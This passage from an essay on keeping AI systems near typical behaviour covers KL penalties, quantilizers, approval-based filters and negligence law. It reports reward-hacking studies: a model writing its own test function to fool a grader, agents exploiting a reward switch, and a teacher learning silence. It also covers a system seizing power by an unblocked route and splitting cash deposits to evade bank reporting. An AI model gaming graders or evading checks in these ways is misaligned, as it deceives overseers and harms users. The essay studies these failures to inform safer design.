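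A defender of typicality could also reply that a person who read these conversations would immediately call them atypical, so the fault lies in using Mixtral's probabilities to measure typicality. This is fair, and it moves the problem back to the first premise. But the third premise is still affected, because a search is far more likely than ordinary use to expose the measure's errors. Mixtral rarely produces silence when it writes conversations by itself, and the silence became common only when an agent had an incentive to seek it.

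### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later work found that a KL penalty can stop an agent from cheating but has a drawback. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on programming problems with a badly designed grader. The model could write its own test function, and the grader gave full marks as long as that function ran without an error. The table shows results with the prompt used in training.

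| Training | Correct solutions (%) | Cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 0 |
| Rewards alone | 45.4 | 49.8 |
| Rewards and an ordinary KL penalty | 40.7 | 0 |
| Rewards and a KL penalty under the default prompt only | 44.2 | 0.2 |

The ordinary penalty prevented the cheating but also most of the improvement. Zhao and colleagues propose the method in the last row, which trains the model under a prompt for programmers but penalizes it only for changes in its behavior with no special prompt. This method kept nearly all of the improvement, although accuracy varied by several points between runs, so the differences in the accuracy column are uncertain. Training with rewards alone also produced a model that cheated in 54% of its answers when a prompt told it not to.

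This is encouraging for designers who want to keep a system near familiar behaviour. The untrained model never cheated in these tests, and the penalty kept it from cheating even though cheating was well rewarded. But Theorem 1 is about a far more capable agent after an event that nobody has seen before, and we can't learn much about that from small models on ordinary programming exercises.

The trade-off in the third row is common. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that a tight penalty limits performance unless the reference is already good, while a loose one lets the system exploit mistakes in its reward. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues described the penalty as part of all cutting-edge language models, but *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that recent work, including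 that on the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo, sometimes omits it.

Others try to correct the score so that the search has less to exploit. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the reward model learns to score unfamiliar answers cautiously, and training with it worked better without a KL penalty than with one. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) had an agent examine surprising new experiences before learning from them. The agent predicts how it would behave with and without learning from an experience, and rejects the experience if learning from it would lead to worse results by the agent's current standards.

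In one game from Opryshko and colleagues, an agent earns points for collecting diamonds and loses them for collecting rocks, until it finds a switch that makes rocks appear to be worth ten points. An ordinary agent then starts collecting rocks. Their agent rejects that lesson, and across seven simple tasks it did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. This works only if the agent's current standards are sound, so its initial experience must contain no cheating, much as a conservative system needs example burritos without poison.

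### Typical steps with an atypical sum

A search can also combine typical actions into a plan that is not typical. US banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000, and it is a crime to split a larger sum to avoid the report. Suppose someone asks an AI system to deposit $180,000 in cash with as little paperwork as possible. It could deposit $9,000 on each of the next 20 business days, and each deposit would look like those of many small businesses.

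A limit on each step won't prevent this. If one cash deposit in 50 is about this size, each adds 3.9 nats, so a limit of 4 nats per deposit will let all 20 through. A limit of 20 nats on the total would stop the system after five deposits, or $45,000, if each one still added 3.9 nats. Cohen and colleagues recommend thinking about total KL divergence for a similar reason. When they doubled the length of the conversations without raising the total limit, the 10-nat teacher was silent about as often as before and the 20-nat teacher was silent more often, although both diverged less from Mixtral per token.

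But the penalty would probably fall as the deposits continued. After several deposits of $9,000, a good model of bank customers would predict another, just as Mixtral came to predict silence. Some honest customers behave like this, such as a restaurant that takes in $9,000 in cash every day, and the restaurant's bank record could be identical to the system's. The two differ in where the money came from and why it arrived in pieces, but a measure based only on the deposits includes neither.

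Quantilizers have a related weakness when they choose one step at a time, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. With q at 0.1, each step can become ten times as likely, so a sequence of six steps can become a million times as likely. A disaster that people would cause once in a million attempts could then become certain. If the system instead applies q once to whole plans, the increase is at most tenfold. But someone then has to supply a base distribution over whole plans, and long plans are hard to collect.

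Even a sound limit on each decision weakens as the decisions add up. If the base rate of catastrophe is h and the system makes n separate decisions, the expected number of catastrophes is at most

n × h / q

With h at one in a million and q at 0.01, 10,000 decisions could cause one catastrophe on average. If the designers want that average to be no more than 0.01, the formula requires q to be at least 1, so the system may only imitate people and not search at all. A widely used assistant could make 10,000 decisions in a few minutes.

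Actions that are each typical can cause harm when many people take them at once. Suppose a bank keeps enough cash to repay 10% of its deposits at short notice. Closing an account is ordinary, and on most days very few customers do it. But suppose 15% of customers, with average balances, rely on copies of the same assistant, and a rumour leads every copy to recommend closing the account on the same morning. If they all follow that advice, the bank won't be able to pay them, even though each copy recommended one typical action to one person.

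## When the atypical instance is better, and what excluding it costs

The argument's fourth premise is that the extra safety is worth what designers give up by excluding atypical instances. For burritos they give up very little, since few people want one unlike any they have eaten. They give up more when people want something nobody has yet made, because the familiar approaches have usually already failed. AI systems helped produce several such things in 2025 and 2026.

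### A counterexample in three lines

In 1939 the mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller proposed the Jacobian conjecture, which is about polynomial maps. These maps turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian measures how much it stretches or shrinks space around each point. If the Jacobian is a constant other than zero, the map never flattens anything, so one can run it backwards near any point. The conjecture was that one can then run it backwards everywhere, so no two inputs give the same output.

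In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that the company's model Claude Fable had found. It turns three numbers x, y and z into these three:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The Jacobian is −2 everywhere, but the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. For the second input, the last line is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

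The mathematician Terence Tao found the counterexample extremely quick to check and considered the formula close to a miracle. Tao (2026) explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the Jacobian of a map like this could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant, all of which must be zero. A polynomial of this size has only 120 coefficients to adjust, or 360 for all three lines, so Tao thought brute force was highly unlikely to find such a map. Mathematicians have since explained the example geometrically, which makes it look less miraculous. The conjecture is still open for maps of two numbers.

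A conservative concept would have excluded this map. Before July 2026, every known polynomial map with a constant, non-zero Jacobian could be run backwards, so a narrow boundary around the examples would have required reversibility. A conservative learner can't tell which shared features are essential and which only reflect the habits of the people who collected the examples, so it requires them all. This protects people from unforeseen poisons, but it also rules out any counterexample to a belief that fits everything seen so far.

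However, humans decided to look for a counterexample. According to 观察者网's *87年的数学猜想被AI轻松推翻，意味着什么* (2026), a Chinese news article, leading mathematicians had spent 87 years trying to prove the conjecture. The mathematician Akhil Mathew asked Alpöge whether they could find a counterexample instead, and Alpöge gave the task to the model.

### A proof of 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude and written as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge published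 no ordinary paper with it because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, so the conclusion here was typical and only the proof was atypical. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked that day's three AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them, and the Riemann proof came last.

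The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof was correct. Volunteers had confirmed that the code proved the right statement, and several independently written programs had accepted the proof. A proof too long for anyone to read can contain malicious code that nobody notices, so the programs were run on an inert copy, where such code could not interfere.

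Torres also describes a more traditional kind of proof. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several readers using AI models had reported problems in it. One pair of proofs can't establish much, but a computer check is clearly better evidence that a proof is right than a familiar form is.

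At first, people could not learn much from the proof because of its unusual form. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, that reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but does not fully prove any of them. But by 25 November the Lean proof had a version of only 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Something atypical can become much more familiar within a week of first appearing.

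### Antibiotics unlike the ones in use

Bacteria evolve defences against the antibiotics people use, and a defence against one often works against similar ones. A new antibiotic is therefore more useful if it is unlike the old ones, for much the same reason that a password is safer if few people have chosen it.

In *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design*, Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues (2025) used AI models to design molecules that might kill the bacteria behind gonorrhoea and staph infections. In one approach, they screened more than ten million chemical fragments by computer and had the models build on the promising ones. In the other, the models designed whole molecules freely. The researchers made 24 of the designs, and seven killed bacteria selectively. The two best worked in different ways against drug-resistant strains and reduced infections in mice.

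An earlier discovery was a very strange antibiotic but a fairly ordinary drug candidate. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery*, Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to predict which molecules stop bacteria from growing, and used it to search a library of existing compounds. The network identified a compound that other researchers had investigated as a diabetes treatment. The compound, which Stokes and colleagues named halicin, killed many kinds of bacteria, though its structure was unlike that of conventional antibiotics. A system restricted to typical antibiotics would have missed it, even though it could have been found among typical drug candidates.

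Excluding strange molecules would bring some safety here. Doctors have given penicillin to a great many people and know a good deal about its side effects, whereas nobody knows from experiments on mice what a new molecule will do to a person. The usual way to find out is a clinical trial, which starts with a few volunteers.

### Which part was unusual

| Case | Result | Method | Immediate effect |
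|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian counterexample | Unlike every known example | An AI search for a counterexample, when most people had looked for a proof | A formula anyone can check |
| Riemann proof | What most mathematicians expected | 17 million lines of code | A theorem |
| Antibiotics from 2025 | Unlike existing drugs | AI design, followed by ordinary laboratory tests | Fewer bacteria in infected mice |

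A conservative concept limits results, and a conservative plan limits methods. In each of these cases, at least one of the two limits would have prevented the whole benefit, even though the immediate effects were harmless. The fourth premise is therefore weakest for ideas and designs that the system hands over to people, and stronger when the system acts on the world itself. The distinction isn't perfect, because a result on paper can have drastic effects once somebody uses it. A fast new method for factoring large numbers would also be only a formula, but it could expose a great deal of encrypted traffic.

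How much is lost depends on how rarely people would think of the valuable option. In Yates (2026), *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, a mathematician compares the proof to Move 37, which AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's model of human players gave that move a probability of about one in 10,000. A quantilizer that imitated those players with q at 0.01 could make the move at most 100 times as likely, so it would play it at most once in 100 such positions. To play it every time, the quantilizer would need a q of 0.0001, which would also raise the limit on expected harm to 10,000 times the human level.

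The loss would be almost total for the Jacobian counterexample. Suppose a mathematician had a one-in-a-billion chance of writing it down on any given day. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 would raise that daily chance to at most one in ten million, and even at that rate it would need about 27,000 years on average.

Looking only at famous successes exaggerates the value of atypical instances, though. Krishnan and colleagues made 24 molecules, chosen as the best of a far larger number of designs, and 17 of the 24 did not work as intended. Judging the premise fairly requires a sample that includes the failures.

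### Mostly conventional, with a few unusual combinations

In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) analysed 17.9 million scientific papers. For every pair of journals that a paper cited together, they compared how often the pair occurred in the literature with how often it would occur by chance. A paper counted as conventional if its middle-ranking pair was very common and as novel if its rarest pairs were unusual enough, so it could be both.

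Papers that relied mostly on very conventional combinations and added a few unusual ones had the highest impact. They were about twice as likely as the average paper to be among the most cited, and they did better than papers that were unusual throughout.

The Riemann proof has a similar structure. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, describes it as one hard estimate and two well-understood transformations of that estimate. Torres relays number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Alpöge and Claude put together materials that specialists already knew, but in an unfamiliar way.

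Boyack and Klavans (2014) argued in *Atypical combinations are confounded by disciplinary effects* that differences between fields account for part of the 2013 result. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, studied papers that cited pairs of journals nobody had cited together before. The success of these papers varied more, and they were more likely to end up among the most cited in the long run. But they tended to appear in less prominent journals, and recognition took longer, so anyone who judged them after three years would have underrated them.

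Citations measure attention rather than benefit, and a harmful paper can attract both praise and criticism. Still, these results suggest that a filter loses less if it is applied to the whole rather than to each part. A filter that rejected a paper for containing any unusual combination would remove the most successful group, while one that required only that most combinations be ordinary would keep it. It would also be easier to get something harmful past the second filter, since a burrito with one drop of poison is mostly ordinary.

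### How a preference for familiar text narrows a model

Language models already exclude many atypical responses, though hardly anyone intended this. Someone who asks a chatbot for a joke about coffee five times may get the same joke five times. Researchers call this mode collapse. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trace it partly to the human ratings developers use to train models, because raters tend to prefer text that seems familiar.

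To separate familiarity from correctness, they used a set of answers that people had rated both for correctness and for overall helpfulness. It yielded 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same request and had the same correctness rating. They measured how familiar each answer was by the probability that a language model gave to it before any training on human preferences, averaged over its tokens. Then they fitted this formula to the helpfulness ratings:

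score(y) = quality(y) + α × log original(y)

Here original(y) is the probability of answer y under the untrained model, and α is the weight that raters give to familiarity. If raters cared only about quality, α would be zero. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using one model's probabilities and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another's.

Equally correct answers can differ in quality. Familiar wording is often easier to read, and a rater who finds the clearer answer more helpful isn't showing a bias. Part of the measured preference may therefore be for clarity.

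Whatever its origin, the preference has a predictable effect on training. As before, training on these scores with a KL penalty of weight β makes each answer's probability proportional to

original(y) × exp[score(y) / β]

The score contains α × log original(y). Dividing that term by β and taking the exponential turns it into original(y) raised to the power α/β. Multiplying by the original(y) already in front gives

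new(y) ∝ original(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp[quality(y) / β]

The last factor is the same for equally good answers, so only the exponent matters. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. The table applies the formula to four equally good jokes.

| Joke | Original model (%) | α = β (%) | α = 4β (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 53 | 79 |
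| B | 30 | 30 | 19 |
| C | 20 | 13 | 2.5 |
| D | 10 | 3 | 0.1 |

Joke D nearly disappears because it was less familiar to begin with, not because anyone decided it was bad. Weakening the KL penalty lowers β, which raises the exponent and makes the collapse worse. So if raters prefer the familiar, letting the model move further from the original can make its output more typical.

The measured weights do not show how strong this effect is in practice. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the derivation uses the total for the whole answer. If every answer has 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total. With β at 0.1, the exponent would be about 1.06 rather than 6.7.

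Their remedy needs no further training. The user asks, for example, for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, instead of one joke. A typical reply to that request is a varied list, which can include some unusual jokes. In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking directly. It also raised people's ratings by 25.7% and recovered about two-thirds of the original model's variety. More capable models gained more.

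Zhang and colleagues report no loss of safety or factual accuracy. This is evidence against the idea that the most typical answer is the safe one, but it is not evidence that very strange outputs are safe. The method recovers variety that models learned from human writing, and a less common joke is still the sort people tell. The models had already been through safety training, and the result suggests that asking for variety did not undo it. These findings do not extend to plans with lasting effects.

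### Where the narrowing comes from

If human preferences were the main cause of the narrowing, it should appear mostly when developers train a model on those preferences. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, examined this in two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. The models wrote short stories before fine-tuning, after learning to imitate example answers, and after learning from human or automated preferences between answers. A model from the other family measured how predictable each story was.

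Nearly all of the change came at the imitation stage, after which OLMo-2's stories were 9.2% less surprising per token and Zephyr's were 24.9% less. Preference training added nothing further. By another measure, which compared how predictable the stories were under a model family's own trained and untrained versions, the narrowing continued during preference training. Human ratings therefore probably explain part of the narrowing, but a model can become more predictable without them.

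Developers increasingly use language models to judge other models' work. If training also made these judges prefer predictable writing, they would mark down original work. The same study tested for this by asking judges which of two stories was better. No trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story rose by even one percentage point. The estimates are rough because the test used only ten writing prompts, and the data can't rule out an increase of about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. The models were also small, and larger ones may behave differently.

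The wording of the question mattered more. When asked which text was "more creative", every trained judge failed a basic check that paired a story with the same words in random order. One judge chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. All of them passed when asked which text was "better". Asking these models how creative a text is would therefore be a mistake for a designer who wants a filter to let good unusual work through.

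### Restoring variety, and losing it at a cut-off

Collapse can be avoided. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures diversity by the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. For the four jokes above, that chance is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 30%, in the original model and about 66% in the last column. Dividing 1 by this chance gives the effective number of choices, which falls from 3.3 to 1.5.

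Skobelev and colleagues compared four language models with people who had answered three large social surveys. Three of the four models repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as much as people did. On programming problems, where the measure was the similarity of two solutions, some models started out more varied than people and others less. Further training on real human answers moved the models towards the human level from either side. The researchers also prove that the chance that two model answers match and the chance that two human answers match can't differ by more than the square root of the KL divergence from the people to the model. A model that imitates people closely enough must therefore be about as varied as they are.

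This helps anyone who wants a simulated survey or a less repetitive chatbot, but it doesn't help with the Jacobian conjecture. Human mathematicians never found the counterexample, so a perfect imitation of them wouldn't have found it either.

A filter that cuts off improbable text can also remove good text. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, tested whether the words a model ranks as likely are also the acceptable ones. At a given point in a text, they took candidate next tokens from throughout the model's ranking, had the model finish the text from each one, and had another model judge whether the result made sense. Good and bad candidates were mixed far down the list, so a strict cut-off discarded many good continuations and a loose one let in nonsense.

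Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that larger models ranked the candidates only slightly better across the model families they compared. A filter strict enough that 80% of what it kept was good lost most of the good alternatives. The losses multiply as a text gets longer. If a cut-off keeps 90% of the good continuations at each step, only 12% of the good texts remain possible after 20 steps, and 0.5% after 50. The researchers prove that the decline is exponential whenever enough steps have a loss like this, though their direct measurements covered at most three steps in a row.

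Most of the texts that such a filter removes are ordinary sentences that begin in a less common way, and excluding them makes nobody safer. When asked to name a random city, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered Valparaíso in Chile, though any other city would have been just as safe.

### The cost to superhuman performance

How much a system loses by staying near human behaviour depends on the task. Suppose the quality of people's attempts at some job follows a bell curve. A quantilizer that picks from the best 1% of attempts will do about 2.7 standard deviations better than the mean, on average. Picking from the best one in a million raises this only to 4.9, and it multiplies the limit on expected harm by 10,000. For jobs like this, such as writing a clear letter or planning a delivery route, the fourth premise looks sound, because designers can exclude very rare attempts and lose little. The premise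 fails for work in which one attempt in a billion is worth more than all the others combined.

Cohen and colleagues list a possible loss of performance among the main limitations of their cautious imitator. They offer a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" but "no roadmap to A+ performance". A decently superhuman system, such as one that never got tired and always worked as well as a good expert does on a rare good day, would still be extremely useful.

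But their advice to limit total divergence, rather than divergence per step, especially restricts long, original work. Suppose each line of the Riemann proof departed from what people would have written by an average of only 0.001 nats. The whole proof would then need 17,000 nats. A budget of 20 nats, the larger of the two in the silent-teacher experiment, would run out after 20,000 lines, and even the 76,000-line version would need 76 nats. A total limit that stops someone from splitting up cash deposits would also stop the proof. Designers could exclude a proof's lines from the total and count only what the system does in the world, but they would then need some way other than typicality to decide which outputs can do harm.

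## Adding a standard of what is acceptable

A burrito can be typical and still be bad, so designers have to add a judgment of acceptability, meaning the informed approval of the people affected or responsible. They could build it into the examples, apply it as a separate test, or express it by choosing someone or something worth imitating.

### Approved examples instead of common ones

The smallest change is for the designers to collect examples of burritos that someone has examined and would be willing to serve, instead of things that people have labelled "burrito". The system still stays close to its examples, with a boundary as narrow as before. Yudkowsky's conservative plans already allow for this, since they can resemble plans the user has approved.

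Adding a standard of what is acceptable deals with harms that are common and easy to see. A coding agent that imitates a library checked by security experts will copy fewer flaws than one that imitates whatever code is in the folder, and a list of approved ways to make people smile would not include heroin.

Hidden harms remain after people review the plans a system learns from. Suppose it learns from 1,000 plans that people have used, of which 100 do obvious harm, 20 do harm that nobody would notice from reading them, and 880 are fine. If reviewers remove the 100 obviously harmful plans, the share of harmful plans falls from 12% to 2.2%. But the share with hidden harm rises slightly, from 2% to 2.2%, and each of those plans now has a reviewer's approval.

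Approved examples are therefore only as reliable as the information the approvers had. Someone who approves a burrito from a photograph has judged only its appearance. Tasting it would tell them more, and a laboratory test more still. Reviewers of plans often need to know what happened after the plans were carried out. Bad food usually makes people ill within days, but builders who approved asbestos insulation would have had to wait decades to see the cancers it caused. Doctors also approved of putting babies to sleep on their fronts.

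It also matters who approves. A manager may like a cost-cutting plan that the staff would hate, and a list of approved plans will usually record only the manager's opinion.

Approval is also slow to collect. If a careful review takes an hour, one person can review about 2,000 plans in a working year, while there are billions of unreviewed records of human behaviour. With fewer examples, a conservative boundary is narrower and excludes more harmless plans. Designers might therefore train a program to predict what reviewers would approve and have the system search for plans with high predicted approval. That search would favour plans that impress reviewers, including plans whose faults reviewers can't see.

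### A separate test for harm

Designers could instead keep the common examples and check each option for harm before the system acts. The check might be a list of forbidden things, a classifier or a panel of people. NIST's rule about common passwords similarly rejects "123456", however typical it is.

Whoever designs such a test has to know what to look for. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes a standard worry called the "nearest unblocked neighbor". If designers succeed in making a system unwilling to lie, it may still find a way to seize power without lying. Similarly, Yudkowsky's smile-making system turned to the brain's own opiates when its programmers penalized drugs.

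The problem gets worse as the number of harmful routes open to the system grows. Suppose a test has a 99% chance of blocking each route, independently of the others. The chance that it blocks every route is about 90% with ten routes and about 0.004% with 1,000. Carlsmith therefore thinks the worry is greatest when a system has a very large number of ways to take over, and that designers should also reduce that number by restricting what the system can do.

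The table shows which check would reject each kind of harm, to help readers judge whether typicality is still needed once there is a harm test.

| Where the harm occurs | The test's authors foresaw it | They did not foresee it |
|---|---|---|
| In typical instances | Harm test (a common password) | Neither (front sleeping in 1960) |
| Only in atypical instances | Both (a burrito with botulinum, if botulinum is on the list) | Typicality (a burrito with ricin, if ricin is not) |

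Suppose a system could find 1,000 harmful plans, and the designers of the harm test foresaw the harm in 800 of them. Of those 800, 300 are typical and 500 atypical. Of the other 200, 20 are typical and 180 atypical. The harm test alone lets 200 harmful plans through and requiring typicality alone lets 320 through, but together they let through only 20. The figures are invented, but they show that typicality is still useful alongside a harm test, because it can block plans whose harm the designers did not foresee.

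Typicality also helps the harm test. If the test is a learned classifier, it will probably make more mistakes on strange plans, because its training included few of them. If the system proposes only ordinary plans, the test only has to classify the kind of plan it handles well.

As people learn about more harms, they can add them to the test, which leaves fewer for typicality to cover. But a more capable system can also generate more strange plans, and its designers may not be able to list dangers as fast as the system finds them.

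The test also needs the right weight. If a system loses 1,000 points for harming someone, it will still accept a plan that earns 50 points and has a 1% chance of harm, because the expected loss is only 10 points. If the designers raise the penalty to a million points, the system will reject that plan, but it will also refuse to run an errand worth 5 points that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful accident, because the expected loss is again 10 points. An absolute ban on risk would rule out almost everything. Carlsmith guesses that absolute prohibitions are a bad idea and that the weight has to be balanced. Designers can start from the risks people ordinarily take, though people may be wrong to take some of them.

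### Imitating the best cases

A harm test removes bad options but doesn't make the remaining ones good. Designers who want better-than-ordinary work might have a system imitate an exemplary case, such as an expert's plan or the best nurse on a ward. They would need to agree on who is exemplary, and the tree professionals in Chicago show that even experts differ. They would also need to know the expert's reasons. A surgeon may skip a routine step after noticing something unusual about a patient, and a system that copies the omission without noticing the same thing may skip the step for patients who need it.

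A larger problem arises when a system searches for the best score. Suppose the nurses on a ward wash their hands 15 times a shift on average, and the best nurse does so 40 times. The designers could turn these figures into a goal in several ways, where x is the number of washes.

| Goal | Rule | Result of a strong search |
|---|---|---|
| Match the best nurse | Maximize −\|x − 40\| | 40 washes |
| Be as careful as possible | Maximize x − 15 | Constant washing and no patients treated |
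| Be careful enough, then save time | Require x ≥ 30, then minimize time | Exactly 30 very quick washes |

Under the standard "as careful as possible", the best nurse only shows which direction is good, and more care than hers always counts as better. This aims at an ideal, like judging diet foods by how few calories they have, and it brings back the edge cases that conservatism was supposed to prevent. Matching the best nurse gives a stopping point, but only for the features that the designers measure. If they count only washes, 40 one-second rinses would meet the standard.

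Carlsmith favours something like the last row. An honest person makes sure that an action is honest enough and then chooses on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action available. Similarly, recognizing a cat in an unfamiliar photograph is easier than producing the most cat-like image possible, because recognition doesn't push the concept of a cat to its limit.

After a system meets a threshold, whatever else it pursues still pushes its behavior toward the minimum that passes. Carlsmith acknowledges that the boundaries of a category like lying will come under this kind of pressure. The nurse's 30 washes, for example, become as short as the rule allows. Designers therefore have to set the threshold so that even the worst behavior that passes is acceptable.

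Carlsmith also suggests that edge cases may be less dangerous when the ideal applies to a single action. A system that chooses its most honest possible reply might blurt out embarrassing truths, but controlling the world wouldn't make that reply more honest. A system that tries to maximize the number of honest statements has a reason to seek power, since power would help it produce them. "Do what the best nurse would do now" would therefore be safer than "bring about as much excellent nursing as possible". Carlsmith offers this as a guess and would like to see more rigorous arguments on both sides.

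### The tugs without radios

Negligence law has long dealt with a version of this problem. People who injure others by taking less than reasonable care have to pay for the damage, and defendants often reply that they did what everyone in their trade does. Hand (1932) considered that defense in *The T. J. Hooper*, a case before a federal appeals court in New York.

In March 1928, two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were each towing three coal barges up the coast from Virginia. They passed a safe anchorage at the Delaware Breakwater around midnight in fair weather. The next day a gale rose, and each tug lost a barge. The trial judge found that the tugs were unseaworthy because they had no working radio receivers, with which the crews could have heard weather warnings in time to take shelter. The judge divided the damages because the barges were also unfit. They leaked, and their pumps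 failed.

The tug owner appealed and lost. Whitney's *Economics 319* reproduces Hand's reasoning about custom. Only one line of tugs supplied its crews with radios. The *Montrose* and the *Hooper* had only broken sets that belonged to crew members, who used them partly as toys. But a suitable radio was cheap, fairly reliable and a great protection. Hand accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common care, but wrote of common care that "strictly it is never its measure", because a whole trade may be slow to adopt a useful device. Judges still quoted the opinion decades later, and Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* lists a case from 2000 that repeats Hand's line that "courts must in the end say what is required".

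In Hand's view, then, common practice is good evidence of what is reasonable but can't settle the matter. Hand's own reasons compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. In a 1947 case about another barge, Hand wrote this as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident it would prevent and L the loss. If a radio cost $100 a year and removed a 1% yearly chance of losing a $50,000 tow, the owner would be negligent to do without one, since 100 is less than 500. No figure for how many other tugs have radios appears in the formula.

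*Helling v. Carey* (1974) applied the same idea to doctors. Barbara Helling had seen two eye specialists for years before they measured the pressure in her eyes. By then she was 32, and glaucoma had destroyed much of her sight. Eye specialists did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The Supreme Court of Washington State quoted Hand's passage about custom and nevertheless held the doctors negligent, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless.

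The decision was controversial. The court had one blinded patient before it, not all the healthy people whom doctors would have to test. If the test gave a false alarm for 5% of healthy patients, testing 25,000 people would find one real case and produce about 1,250 false alarms. In 1975 the state's legislature passed a law meant to restore the professional standard. An outside judgment of what is acceptable can correct a custom, but it can also be wrong, and sometimes the custom exists for a good reason.

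### Between common care and ideal care

In most negligence cases, judges don't apply a formula, and they often leave jurors to decide what "reasonable" means. In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, Tobia (2018) found that ordinary people's judgments combined the average and the ideal. In one experiment, 48 people online judged the 20 topics that Bear and Knobe had used to study "normal", and another experiment covered 13 quantities from real legal rules.

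| Quantity | Average | Reasonable | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks before a criminal trial | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| Weeks in which a buyer can return a product | 4 | 5 | 6 |

For trials, the reasonable figure lies 70% of the way from the average to the ideal, and for returns it lies halfway. If the average wait for a trial doubled to 34 weeks while the ideal and the weights stayed the same, people would call about 15 weeks reasonable. A bad custom therefore shifts this standard less than it shifts the average, but still shifts it. A system that learned from jurors what is reasonable would become less strict as the practice around it got worse.

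Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, concludes from more recent studies that people don't judge reasonableness by weighing costs and benefits or by applying a demanding moral standard. Hand's formula is therefore poor evidence of what ordinary people mean by "reasonable". Tobia thinks courts should follow the ordinary meaning, but the legal scholar Peter Westen, whom Tobia quotes, objects that "average is not the same as right".

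Tobia reads the jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes as defining reasonable care by the average conduct of prudent people, although Holmes has a reputation for equating it with average care. On Tobia's reading, the standard resembles a system that stays typical of approved examples, because someone decides who counts as prudent before taking the average.

### Where the comparison with the law fails

Courts judge after the harm has happened. The barges sank in 1928, and by the time the appeals court ruled in 1932, everyone knew that there had been a gale and which precaution would have helped. A designer has to judge an AI system's plan before it is carried out, without knowing which features of the plan will matter. Courts can also order the loser to pay damages, which encourages others to take care, but damages could not compensate anyone if a catastrophe killed everyone.

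The law also relies on defendants having ordinary human options. Companies do look for loopholes, but a tug captain doesn't consider millions of strange routes to find one that a jury would barely accept. A standard as vague as "reasonable" works tolerably well because jurors fill in the details in each case, and because few cases are as strange as a universe full of molecular smiley faces. The designers of an AI system would have to supply the jurors' judgment in a form the system can use.

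Finally, Hand could point to a tug line that had already installed radios, which showed that the precaution was practical. If one AI system ran every tug on the coast and followed common practice, there might be no such example.

### What OpenAI puts first

AI companies have to make similar choices when they write down how their models should behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach". The stated basis for good behaviour is therefore what people want and value rather than what is typical.

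The Spec gives common practice a place, since its value of care includes following relevant social and professional norms. But this is only one part of one value, so norms deserve respect but don't determine whether an action is right. Hand treated the custom of tug owners in much the same way.

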